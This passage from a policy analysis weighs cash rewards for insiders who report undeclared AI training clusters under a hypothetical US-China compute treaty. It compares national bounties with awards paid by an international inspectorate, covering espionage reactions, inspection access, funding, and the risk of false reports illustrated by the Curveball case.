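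China's visible response to Ellis was mainly verbal. The commerce ministry accused the United States of "bandit logic", demanded that it stop spying on Chinese companies, and threatened to punish offenders under laws such as the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that Ellis's remarks also raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders. Cuba's deputy foreign minister likewise answered an American recruitment appeal in October by calling the CIA an organisation of state terrorism, according to CGTN's *Cuba slams CIA's record following US recruitment appeal* (2026). Neither government would have publicised any new surveillance of its own staff, so the public record may understate the reaction.

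The United States also punishes leaks of AI technology, even when it can't prove that a foreign government was behind them. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a federal judge threw out part of the verdict in August. The judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade-secret conviction, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and the evidence did not prove that he intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Two months later, Washington imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, including a company he had founded. He was appealing at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned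 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding allegedly acted to build a business, and his case involved no public bounty. Like the Chinese travel rules, the case suggests that governments would have reasons to guard valuable AI work even if State A never advertised a bounty.

### If China made the offer

A useful check on an American bounty is to consider the reverse, in which Beijing promises $10 million to any employee of a US laboratory who can prove that the company trained a model past the treaty's cap.

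The US government has already reacted to foreign offers much more modest than a national bounty. In June 2026, the FBI seized 13 websites that, according to US officials, belonged to a Chinese effort to recruit Americans with access to sensitive information. The sites posed as consulting companies and advertised jobs for people who held, or had held, security clearances (Tucker 2026, *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*). Recruits were offered money for reports about their work. A week earlier, the United States and its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had publicly warned about similar approaches. The FBI found the sites partly because some targets thought the arrangement odd and came forward.

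Those websites used false identities, and their operators wanted government secrets. An open offer for evidence of a treaty violation would deceive nobody and have a more respectable purpose. American officials might accept this distinction in principle but would still have to consider what else an employee might hand over for $10 million.

They would also judge the offer in an atmosphere of suspicion. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. In December, the CIA's director broadly confirmed that a businesswoman suspected of taking secrets from the chip company Nvidia had ties to Chinese intelligence, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese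 Spy Ties* (2026). He thought it helpful that the matter came to light while the United States still led in AI.

An employee who took the Chinese money would be in a weaker legal position than Ding. The espionage charges against him failed because prosecutors couldn't prove that he meant to work with Beijing, and a payment from Beijing could help them prove this. Washington would probably also block the contact site, warn laboratories and vet their staff more closely. This might harm innocent employees, especially those with relatives in China. Some witnesses at a House hearing on AI espionage in June already cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

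If that is how Washington would behave, it should expect Beijing to treat an American bounty as recruitment and to create its own. The two countries might not benefit equally. Coe and Vaynman argue that open societies are easier to monitor from outside, so China could learn more from American newspapers and company announcements and would have less need to pay for information. But American engineers can travel and meet foreigners more freely, which would make them easier to approach.

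The reversal does not show that a bounty would fail. Governments routinely punish foreign spies while employing their own, and State A might accept B's anger in exchange for better information.

### Whether an open offer adds much to existing espionage

Defenders of national bounties can reply that B already assumes A is spying on it. 凤凰网's *三问美国情报头子* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Chinese news site, largely supports this. It describes American espionage against China as long-standing and extensive, and only Ellis's public candour as unusual. If Beijing already guards its laboratories against the CIA, an advertisement may give it little new reason to tighten security.

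Unlike secret recruitment, an open offer reaches technicians, accountants and cleaners at the same time, and State B cannot tell which of them have read it. A CIA officer has to choose whom to approach, so B's security service can concentrate on the people most likely to attract the officer's attention. A would want to publish the reward for these reasons, but B might respond by extending its controls to people it had previously left alone. The Korean leaflets had a small effect of this kind when they helped trigger the investigation of No Kum-sok.

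Ellis's speech offers a modest test of how strong the reaction is. He named AI, semiconductors and biotechnology, so if Beijing was responding to him, it should soon have tightened travel rules in all three fields, and by more than in valuable industries he did not mention, such as batteries. The September restrictions on families reportedly covered AI and chip executives, but the report did not mention biotechnology. That fits concern over Manus slightly better than a response to the speech, though it is only one report and Beijing may have acted elsewhere without publicity.

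A real bounty would allow a better test. Researchers could look for sudden changes in exit bans, in the number of people credited on technical papers and in attendance at foreign conferences, and could compare companies named in the offer with similar companies that were not. Internal notices would help if they mentioned the reward. State A's intelligence service would have to supply the most important evidence, a comparison of how many useful reports it received before and after the offer. If reports rose while State B's controls followed their earlier trend, the fear of a spiral would look exaggerated. If B tightened its controls and A's sources stopped reporting, the offer would have made the treaty harder to verify.

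## The case for rewards paid by an international inspectorate

When State A offers a national bounty, State B cannot tell what State A is really buying. If an international inspectorate paid the reward, the two governments could settle that beforehand in a treaty specifying what evidence inspectors may pay for and how they must collect it. Engineers in both countries would get the same offer.

### An idea from nuclear disarmament

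Disarmament planners in the late 1950s had a problem much like that of the hidden chip cluster. Inspectors could watch reactors and test sites, but a government might already have hidden some bombs. *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), edited by the Columbia University engineer Seymour Melman, discussed "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would report secret weapons work to an international body. In 1961 the arms-control analyst Lewis Bohn wrote about inspectors who would question people as well as examine equipment.

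Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted to change the law those citizens lived under. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta describes their 1958 book, *World Peace through World Law*, as a minimalist plan for world government that would abolish war by rewriting much of the UN Charter. Under such a charter, a citizen who exposed a hidden weapon would be upholding a law that also bound her own government.

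The idea of paying informants arose early. Clark and Sohn seem to have envisaged both rewards and asylum for them, and the physicist Leo Szilard imagined large cash rewards in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a story about how the world came to disarm. No government tried either scheme.

Later writers put more weight on a duty to report. In 1993 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, argued for societal verification, the use of reports from citizens and employees to check compliance with an arms agreement. He wanted states that joined a nuclear ban to pass laws making such reporting a right and a civic duty. The German jurist Dieter Deiseroth wrote about the legal side of the idea in 2000. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that campaigners first published in 1997, also relied mainly on a duty to report and protection for people who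 reported.

Proposals for AI treaties have also emphasized protecting whistleblowers rather than paying them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds whistleblower protections in five. Its policy categories do not include payment.

### What prior consent changes

The main change for the engineer who knows about State B's 1,600 undeclared chips is legal. If B has signed a treaty that lets her talk to inspectors, she can see herself as holding her government to a commitment it made.

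In the earlier model of her choice, this affects M, the moral value of reporting. If the treaty raises M from $1 million to $2 million, her total rises from -$0.5 million to $0.5 million with no increase in the reward. Some of her colleagues would not deal with a foreign intelligence service at any price, and an inspectorate might get reports from a few of them, though how many is a guess.

Consent also makes it harder for B to silence its staff without anyone noticing. If A offers a national bounty, B can keep its engineers away from foreigners without giving A grounds for complaint, but keeping them away from inspectors would violate the treaty. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that other states could presume the refusal hid something worse. A would then have grounds to act before anyone had found a chip.

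Because the offer applies to everyone, each government has a reason to keep it narrow. State A's negotiators might want inspectors to learn as much as possible from State B's engineers, but A's own engineers could claim the same reward. The negotiators would have to decide what information they would accept a Google or OpenAI employee giving an international official for $10 million.

This openness could help B coach people before they spoke to the inspectors, because B would know where the inspectors' office was, which staff they had called and what questions they might ask. B would get no such warning of a secret approach from A's intelligence service.

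### Reaching the inspectors

The engineer needs a way to talk that B's security service cannot monitor. Baker and colleagues warn that encrypted web connections, VPNs and the anonymity network Tor do not protect someone who works under a camera or whose computer has a back door, so they favour regular visits to a building that the inspectors guard.

Two of the large companies in the AI supply chain, the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, have around 100,000 employees each, too many for all of them to come in. Baker and colleagues would therefore call in only the most relevant staff and leave tools such as Tor for people whom nobody is watching closely.

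Random selection would give the visitors some cover. Suppose inspectors call in a random 10% of a list of 1,000 AI staff each month, and 15 of those staff know about the forbidden run. Each month, the inspectors would have about an 80% chance of interviewing at least one of the 15. That person may well say nothing, but B would have to prepare all 15 for the interview, and it could not treat a visit as a sign of disloyalty.

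The list is the weak point, since B supplies it and could leave out everyone who works at the undeclared site. Baker and colleagues suggest checking it against publications and social media, and asking whether the number of staff looks normal for the work. If B sends an incomplete group or impostors, one of them might also report the deception. If the engineer published papers at a well-known laboratory until last year, the inspectors can ask for her by name and B has to produce her or explain why not, though B could hide an electrician at the same site much more easily.

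B would load its declarations onto a computer inside the building, and she would check them there while a representative of each side supervised her without being able to see the screen. The inspectors would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They would use it to check whether B had shown her the same declarations it gave them. She looks through the list of chip clusters and finds that hers is missing.

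The European Union already has a simpler channel. Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the European Commission opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025 for people who work with AI providers, including contractors and shareholders. They can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI law anonymously and in any official EU language. An inspectorate could copy most of this for suppliers and foreign contractors, who have less to fear from B's police.

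### What the inspectors may buy

The engineer knows far more than the inspectors need to know. Baker and colleagues would let her describe the violation in general terms and give the inspectors enough information to investigate it. She could not hand over digital copies of B's models, data or code unless some technology kept them confidential.

This limit hardly hinders the inspectors when the breach is an undeclared cluster, because an address and a rough chip count are enough to describe it.

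Even a breach of the 10²⁴ cap takes surprisingly little technical detail. The size of a training run is roughly

C = N × r × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each performs per second, and t is the running time in seconds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues implies a rate of about 10¹⁵ for an H100 working hard. At that rate, 1,600 chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, four times the cap. The engineer has to say how many chips there are, how long they have been running and that they are training a single model. State A would learn something about B's ambitions from this, but nothing that would help it build a better model.

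Other violations are harder to describe without giving away secrets. If B has faked the computing logs at a declared site, the best proof may be the software that faked them. Under the rule, the engineer could explain how the software works and tell the inspectors which part of the log to re-run, but she would have to leave the software itself behind. Her explanation may be enough for skilled inspectors.

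The inspectorate has to keep secrets out of its offices, because an official who opens a file to check for secrets has already seen them. Insiders who come to report should therefore leave phones and storage drives outside, and inspectors should write down the insiders' answers to agreed questions. Offering no extra money for technical material would remove much of the temptation to smuggle it in.

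Baker and colleagues also suggest that B could learn from its employees whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. This is a useful check on the inspectors, but it gives B's security officers an excuse to question an employee about the visit. I would limit the check to a written complaint that any employee can choose to make.

### Checking the report

The inspectors should not accuse a government on one person's word. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material around the world, already has a routine for checking outside information from states and organisations. This information is a very small part of what the agency holds, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*. Analysts validate it, compare it with the agency's other evidence and raise any inconsistencies with the state concerned. An AI inspectorate could check insiders'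 reports in the same way, using satellite images and records of chip sales and electricity connections.

Knowing a site's address makes all of these more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the same ratio, the engineer's site would draw only 1.6 megawatts. An analyst searching all of State B would probably miss it, but one with the address could check the roof for unusual cooling equipment.

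Sales records have the opposite weakness, since they identify the owner more easily than the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company but matched only 15% of them to specific facilities. The engineer can report which building holds the chips. However, Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller facilities also employ fewer people, so the sites hardest to see from above may have the fewest potential informants.

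Inspectors then have to enter the building, and Scher and colleagues' draft requires State B to give them access within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 1,600 chips would fill 200 servers, which a well-organised crew might load onto lorries in a day. The draft therefore allows officials to watch the site during the wait and search any vehicle that leaves.

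Getting that decision may be the hardest part, because the draft requires consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. If B is one of them, it can veto an inspection of its own secret site.

Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) explains that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and that a state breaks the treaty if it refuses. The IAEA's grounds for a special inspection are narrower, because the state must have filed a special report or the agency must have judged the state's information inadequate. A reward scheme would need something close to the chemical weapons rule. Otherwise, an insider's payment would depend on whether the government she accused allowed the inspection.

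A sudden visit to one obscure building would also suggest to B that an insider had reported it. The inspectors could visit a few innocent sites at the same time to disguise the target, but the draft allows only 20 such inspections a year in each country. With three decoys for every real target, they could follow up five reports a year.

### Deciding whether to pay

If the inspectors find the chips, payment should be close to automatic. A small panel could decide each claim using a published list of awards, with claimants identified only by case number. The panel should be separate from the executive council, where a government that had just lost the argument over an inspection might try to delay payment.

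The chance of payment depends heavily on inspectors' access. Suppose they visit after 80% of credible reports and find enough evidence on 70% of those visits. The engineer then has a 56% chance of being paid. If vetoes reduce the visits to 30% of reports, her chance drops to 21%, and the inspectorate would have to offer almost three times as much to give her the same expected payment. States that want a cheap reward scheme should therefore begin by agreeing on inspections.

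B might still empty the building before inspectors arrive. The panel could then accept other evidence, such as a new power line and industrial cooling in what B had called a warehouse, together with invoices for the missing servers. A partial award would be reasonable in such cases, because otherwise B could deprive an honest informant of her reward by quickly removing the servers.

The size of the award also affects when people report. If the award rose with the scale of the violation, the engineer could earn more by letting the run continue. A flat sum for any undeclared cluster avoids this. Scher and colleagues' draft protects people who report attempted and planned violations, so she could come forward while the builders were still installing racks. Anyone who ordered the violation should receive no award.

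### Protecting the engineer

With a government salary, the engineer could not explain having $10 million in the bank, so the inspectorate would have to hold the money abroad until she left the country. If B never let her leave, she might never be able to spend it.

Scher and colleagues' draft requires states to grant asylum, provide safe-conduct travel papers and arrange secure transit. Its protection against retaliation also extends to close associates whom the report puts at risk. That protection would have covered No Kum-sok's best friend, whom North Korea reportedly executed. But the draft promises asylum only to the whistleblower and her family, so no state would have to take in such a friend if State B retaliated anyway.

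Earlier American laws for defectors were similar. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 act that let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Members of an AI treaty would have to reserve such places before the first report arrived. The engineer would also have to believe that the inspectorate's staff could keep her name secret, which depends on how real inspectorates have treated their sources.

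### If State B punishes reporting anyway

The design so far relies on governments keeping their promise to leave informants alone, but a government willing to break its promise about AI training may break that one too.

Under a protocol to the UN convention against torture, states already make a similar promise not to punish anyone for giving the treaty's inspectors "any information, whether true or false". This does not stop every government from retaliating. The UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which receives this information, says in its policy on reprisals that it often has to deal with them.

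The wording is still worth copying. Scher and colleagues would protect people who report "in good faith", but B could use that condition to deny protection to an engineer who stood to gain $10 million, by claiming that the engineer acted out of greed. A treaty could protect every informant, including those who turn out to be wrong, and pay only those whose reports the inspectors confirm.

The protection also has to start on time. The EU opened its reporting tool in November 2025, but the law protecting its users was not due to apply until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Until then, users had to rely on encryption to hide their identities from their employers. A similar gap at the start of an AI treaty would be especially harmful. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors can track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for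 hidden clusters only when the agreement begins. The engineer's report would therefore be most valuable in the first months, so each state should have to change its secrecy laws before the treaty takes effect.

None of this would protect her from a government prepared to jail her family. In such a state, the treaty-body reward may work little better than a national bounty, except that it makes the interviews harder to avoid and gives other states a clear violation to cite if B refuses to allow them.

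Rewards paid by an international inspectorate have an advantage when the violator is a company. The 1,600 chips might belong to a firm that has hidden them from State B's own regulators, in which case B could want the report as much as State A does. Engineers could then go to the inspectors with their government's approval. If A paid the reward, B would still have to decide whether to prosecute a citizen who had helped it by selling a secret to its rival.

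### Whether an inspectorate could afford it

An award of $10 million, or about €8.7 million if a euro is worth $1.15, is a large sum for an international body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025) published its 2026 budget in a decision of its member states, and the nuclear figures come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

| | OPCW | IAEA |
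|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | €82.9 million | €442.1 million |
| Part spent on verification | €33.2 million | €171.4 million |
| One award as a share of the budget | 10% | 2% |
| One award as a share of verification spending | 26% | 5% |

The OPCW's budget provides for 210 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2026. Even if its whole verification budget were spent on them, each would cost about €158,000, so one award would pay for at least 55 inspections. An AI inspectorate with staff at every large data centre would probably have a bigger budget than the OPCW, so the award would take up a smaller share of it.

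An inspectorate may find it harder to have enough cash when an award is due than to afford the average cost of awards. The OPCW aims to keep between €8 million and €9 million in reserve to cover late payments by members, and a single award could use up that reserve. Thirty-two members were behind on their contributions when the OPCW adopted the budget. The IAEA also has little spare money. Its members froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's level, and it has listed €159 million of further work that it can do only if donors pay.

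An inspectorate should therefore keep the reward money in a separate fund. The OPCW already has special funds, including one for its work in Syria. It can spend that fund only on that work, and any balance carries over from year to year. If an AI inspectorate expected to make one $10 million award every five years, members would need to contribute an average of $2 million a year. But if awards came at random at that rate, there would be an 18% chance of at least one in the first year, before the fund had built up.

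The members could avoid this by paying in the first $10 million when they joined. State B would then have paid its share before anyone accused it of a violation, and could not withhold the money afterwards. Paying the engineer in instalments would be easier on the budget, but the engineer might feel about it as No Kum-sok did about his trust fund. Individual governments could also guarantee the money, though they might then want a say in who received it.

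The $10 million award looks less extravagant compared with the cost of finding the site without the engineer, who can give inspectors the address. Suppose State B has 5,000 buildings that use about as much power as the hidden cluster. Inspectors who picked 20 of them at random each year would have a 0.4% chance of entering the right one. Spending the award on another 55 inspections, if the treaty allowed them, would add only 1.1 percentage points.

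## Whether payment brings true reports

A $10 million award might persuade the engineer in State B to report the 1,600 undeclared chips, but it might also persuade someone who has never seen them to report a data centre that does not exist. Whoever pays has to tell the true reports from the false ones, so a reward's usefulness depends partly on how many false reports come with the true ones.

### Protection without payment

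Some people who want more whistleblowing think that governments should protect insiders but not pay them. Britain's two main financial regulators took this view after their officials visited the American agencies that pay for tips. The FCA and PRA's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note to a parliamentary committee, warned that rewards would attract opportunists with rumours or public information, who could damage innocent people's reputations. It also warned that some traders might lure others into an insider-dealing conspiracy in order to report it, and that a court might distrust a witness who stood to gain. The regulators also disliked the idea of paying bankers, perhaps in the millions, for what was arguably their duty.

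The British regulators doubted that insiders wanted money. Whistleblowers had told them they would prefer better protection for everyone to "large payments to a tiny minority". American agencies paid only when a tip led to a successful case and a fine, while fewer than 1% of the British regulators' own whistleblowing cases ended in a fine. The American schemes also did little to protect whistleblowers, because an agency that kept a whistleblower's name secret could not warn her employer against retaliating. An inspectorate would face the same problem with State B, since any warning about the engineer would identify her.

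The Global Fund, an international body that finances health programmes in poorer countries, also offers no rewards for reporting. It relies on its employees' sense of professional responsibility, according to *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*.

Others hold a milder version of this view. Sit explains in *Whistleblowing* that Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, wants full compensation for any harm they suffer but would accept rewards on top. Sit objects mostly to the American design, partly because it pays only the first person to report, so a second witness has no financial reason to come forward. That would be a serious flaw in an AI treaty, because a second engineer's independent account could be the best available check on the first. A payer could fix it by reserving part of the award for later witnesses.

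Britain's police, tax and competition authorities already paid for information, but the British regulators said that those schemes were mainly for covert informants, who were "very different" from whistleblowers. State A's national bounty looks more like payment to an informant. The objection to paying people to do their duty therefore applies more strongly to the inspectorate's reward, because the inspectorate would be asking the engineer to uphold rules her own government had accepted.

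#### The change in British policy

British policy has since moved towards the American model. In November 2025 the tax authority announced rewards of 15 to 30% of the tax recovered in cases that bring in at least £1.5 million, according to Grant Thornton's *The evolving role of whistleblowing*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), a consultation that opened in October and runs until January 2027, proposes rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office. Claimants could live anywhere and provide information from any country. Britain could therefore pay an employee abroad for evidence about a foreign company, but not for evidence about a foreign government's weapons or computers.

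The change followed several years of lobbying. DLA Piper (2025) reported that RUSI, a security think tank, had urged Britain to abandon its "long-held antipathy" to paying whistleblowers, partly because rewards could attract insiders with first-hand evidence. According to Pinsent Masons, a government-commissioned review then recommended both the consultation and a new offence of knowingly making a false report under any reward scheme.

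Lawyers disagree about UK proposals to pay whistleblowers. Hodge (2026), in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*, quotes white-collar crime specialists who call the step "inevitable". But a lawyer quoted by Ward-Brennan (2026), in *'Moral hazard'*, thought the scheme "fundamentally flawed" because opponents would always question a paid whistleblower's motives. That criticism matters less if inspectors find the chips a whistleblower reported, because the case then no longer depends on the whistleblower's word.

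### What studies of rewards have found

British regulators had little evidence to work with in 2013. The American financial rewards dated from a 2010 law, and US officials reported no significant increase in the number or quality of tips.

The number has grown since. Sit puts tips to the SEC at 5,212 in 2019, and Beri and Baker put them at about 24,980 in the 2024 financial year. The increase is weak evidence for rewards, because a few persistent correspondents can inflate a raw count. Reports to one British regulator also rose, by 55% in 2012 and another 42% in 2013, without any rewards.

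The count also doesn't show how many tips were true. The SEC made awards to 8 people in 2019 and 47 in 2024, fewer than one for every 500 tips received in each year. Many of the other tips may have been accurate but too minor to lead to a fine, and awards often concern tips from earlier years. Still, the figures show how much sorting a reward scheme may need. Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC's office has only 30 to 50 staff for this work.

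A Harvard Business School study used a better comparison. It covered about 1,600 employees who brought cases between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the US government and keep a share of the money recovered. Some federal courts interpreted the law more generously than others, giving whistleblowers more bargaining power in settlements or allowing larger damages. The researchers compared case outcomes in the more and less generous districts. According to Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*, they concluded that cash rewards helped to combat fraud. The law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the study's design is sensible because cases in the generous districts should have gone worse if higher rewards had mainly attracted invented claims.

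Other research supports whistleblowing more clearly than it supports payment. A 2017 study by Call and colleagues, described in a column on the economics website VoxEU, examined American enforcement actions over misleading accounts. It found that when a whistleblower supplied evidence, proceedings began sooner, companies paid more and convicted executives spent longer in prison. The findings do not show what the whistleblowers would have done without a reward. The column also reports that false claims have not been a major problem in the United States, though this rests partly on statements by the agencies that run the reward schemes. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, Spagnolo and Nyrerod complain that even important institutions have criticised rewards without any empirical support.

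Surveys and experiments suggest that money makes people more willing to report. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what people say they would do about wrongdoing, and ten linked financial benefits to a stronger intention to report. Two found that larger sums had a larger effect. In another, incentives made no difference when the participant was close to the wrongdoer, and such closeness may be common in a small, secret team. More than half of the 217 studies asked about imaginary situations, and a stronger intention to report does not show that the resulting reports would be true.

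#### When money weakens a moral motive

Most whistleblowers seem to have other reasons as well. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known cases and found a moral motive in at least 26 and a financial one in eight. A third of the whistleblowers also seem to have held a grudge, but that is no reason to think they were lying. The financial figure is low partly because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. However, Beri and Baker also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to receive a share of the money recovered, and even they gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

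A reward might weaken such motives. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes research in which about half of the people surveyed would accept a nuclear waste store near their homes, but only about a quarter would when researchers offered them compensation. Experiments conflict on whether this happens with whistleblowing, according to a literature review that Beri and Baker cite.

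If offering money does weaken people's moral motive to report, small rewards are the most likely to backfire. Suppose an engineer values reporting for its own sake at $1 million, and any offer of money halves that. A $500,000 reward with an even chance of payment is worth $250,000 to her, so the offer lowers the total value she places on reporting to $750,000 and makes her less willing to report. A $10 million reward easily makes up for the loss, but it also gives people a stronger incentive to make false reports.

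### From fraud to treason

None of these studies covered people who risked prison for treason. Corporate whistleblowers may lose their jobs and friends, and four of the 30 in Beri and Baker's sample received death threats. The engineer in State B could go to prison, and her family might suffer too. Nicholls and colleagues cite one study in which possible financial losses discouraged reporting more than possible gains encouraged it. If the risk of prison has a similar effect, rewards would encourage reporting less in State B than in an American company.

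A few people in Beri and Baker's sample faced similar risks. Three of the four who sought anonymity had leaked US government secrets to journalists or WikiLeaks, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified and imprisoned. None of the three reported through a channel that could have paid them. Their cases show that some people will take such a risk without a reward, but don't show how many more would take it if offered one.

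The closest theoretical work is Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo's *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud* (2021). In their model, severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher penalties for lying. They conclude that reward schemes are not viable where courts cannot reliably tell true reports from false ones, or where whistleblowers are weakly protected.

That is discouraging for both payers, because State B's courts will not protect the engineer, and neither State A nor the inspectorate has a court that can order State B to hand over documents. Punishing liars is also difficult. State A could prosecute a fabricator who had moved to its territory, but not one who stayed in State B. The inspectorate could refuse to pay a suspected liar, but if it also gave the person's name to State B, honest insiders would have good reason to stay silent.

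However, the risk of punishment that deters honest insiders also deters liars in the same country. State B may imprison an employee for contacting a foreign government whether or not her report is true. Someone already living abroad can invent a story about a secret laboratory at much less risk, and may need one to convince his host government that he is worth keeping.

### Curveball and the Iraqi exiles

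Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi was in that position when he reached Munich in November 1999. An Iraqi who had studied chemical engineering, he asked Germany for asylum, saying that he had embezzled government money and would face prison at home. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he changed his story. He said that he had graduated at the top of his class, though he had come last, and that he had helped to build mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

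German intelligence officers questioned him until September 2001 and gave him the asylum he wanted. They did not let American officers interview him but passed on part of what he said, identifying him by the codename Curveball. He never claimed to have made a biological weapon or seen anyone else make one, and the Germans could not confirm his account. His claims still appeared in more than 100 US government reports. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the UN Security Council as part of the American case for war. The CIA concluded in May 2004 that Curveball had made them up.

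The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, supplied other defectors. One, a former Iraqi major, also described mobile laboratories. The US Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but his claim also appeared in Powell's speech, where it seemed to support Curveball's even though both were invented. A presidential commission later found no evidence that the exile group had directed Curveball.

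#### Money, asylum and politics

Curveball had asked for asylum in Germany before he told anyone about the laboratories, and he was not responding to an advertised cash reward, though he did receive enough support to live without working. Tyler Drumheller, a former head of the CIA's European division, thought he was essentially after the German equivalent of a green card. Curveball himself gave a political reason, telling the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had seen a chance to "fabricate something to topple the regime". That explanation flatters him, and he gave it long after the regime had fallen, so the desire to stay in Germany is probably the better explanation for how the story began.

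The Iraqi National Congress's main motive was political. The US government funded the group, including its work collecting information, but its leaders had opposed Saddam Hussein for years and hoped to return to Iraq after his fall. Without payment, they would still have had a political reason to pass on stories that favoured an invasion.

These cases weaken the argument for protection without payment. To an insider who wants to emigrate, a residence permit may be worth more than a large cash reward, and it can tempt a liar just as much. An inspectorate that offered asylum but no cash would still attract people like Curveball. But these cases became famous because the lies had serious consequences, so they don't show how often defectors lie. Saddam's son-in-law, for example, had helped to expose a real weapons programme.

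### How a larger reward can weaken a report

Bayes' rule gives the chance that State B is cheating once a report has arrived. Let v be the chance of a violation before the report. Let a be the chance of receiving a report if there is a violation, and b the chance of receiving one if there is not. The new estimate is

va / [va + (1 − v)b]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a violation has occurred, and that an insider would report one 60% of the time if it had occurred and 10% of the time if it hadn't. A report then raises the estimated chance of a violation from 10% to 40%. If a larger reward increases those reporting rates to 80% and 30%, a report raises the estimate to only about 23%. These figures are invented, but they show how a larger reward can attract more true reports and still make each report less convincing.

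| | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report if B is cheating | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of a report if B is complying | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that B is cheating, after a report | 40% | 23% |
| Chance that B is cheating, after silence | 5% | 3% |

B would be cheating in 100 of 1,000 such situations. The smaller reward would bring true reports in 60 of those 100 and false reports in 90 of the other 900. The larger reward would bring 80 true reports and 270 false ones, which is 20 more true reports and 180 more false ones.

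Whether the larger reward is better depends on how easily the payer can check the reports. With the larger reward, fewer violations go unreported, so an absence of reports is slightly stronger evidence of compliance. But if inspectors can follow up only five reports a year, as in the earlier example with decoy visits, and cannot tell which are most promising, they should expect to find two violations with the smaller reward and about one with the larger.

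A government that treated every report as proof would do much worse, and would be wrong more often than right even with the smaller reward.

### Paying only after corroboration

Paying only for confirmed reports, as Baker and colleagues suggested, makes lying less profitable. If the reward is $10 million, and a check confirms 70% of true reports and 5% of false ones, an honest insider would receive $7 million on average and a liar $500,000.

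Suppose this brings b back down from 30% to 10%. Some honest insiders may also stay silent because they fear that B will move the chips before anyone looks, so suppose that a falls from 80% to 70%. A report now raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 44%, almost twice the figure without the condition. If the check then confirms the report, the chance rises to 92%.

Most of that last increase comes from the check. If the payer had rewarded every report and then made the same check, a confirmed report would still have meant an 81% chance of a violation. The payment rule adds the rest and also saves inspectors from investigating many of the false reports.

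In this example, a report that fails the check still leaves a 20% chance that B is cheating, up from 10% before the report arrived, so State A would want to keep watching the site. The engineer might well have told the truth, but she would be paid nothing unless the payer also made partial awards.

The rule works only if the check is hard to fool. A liar could pick a real warehouse with a new power line and claim that it contained chips. If satellite images of the power line were enough to earn the award, the rule would hardly deter him. The payer should therefore ask for something that an outsider could not guess or look up, such as the layout of the racks inside, and keep the exact test secret.

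Conditional payment would not have stopped Curveball, who wanted to stay in Germany and got asylum without anyone confirming his story. Making asylum depend on confirmation would be cruel to an honest engineer whose evidence had disappeared, since State B might imprison her if she returned. A payer could instead base asylum on the danger she faced, and first check simpler facts, such as where she had worked. Even a modest check would have helped in 1999, because Curveball had lied about his university record as well as the laboratories.

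### Which payer can check better

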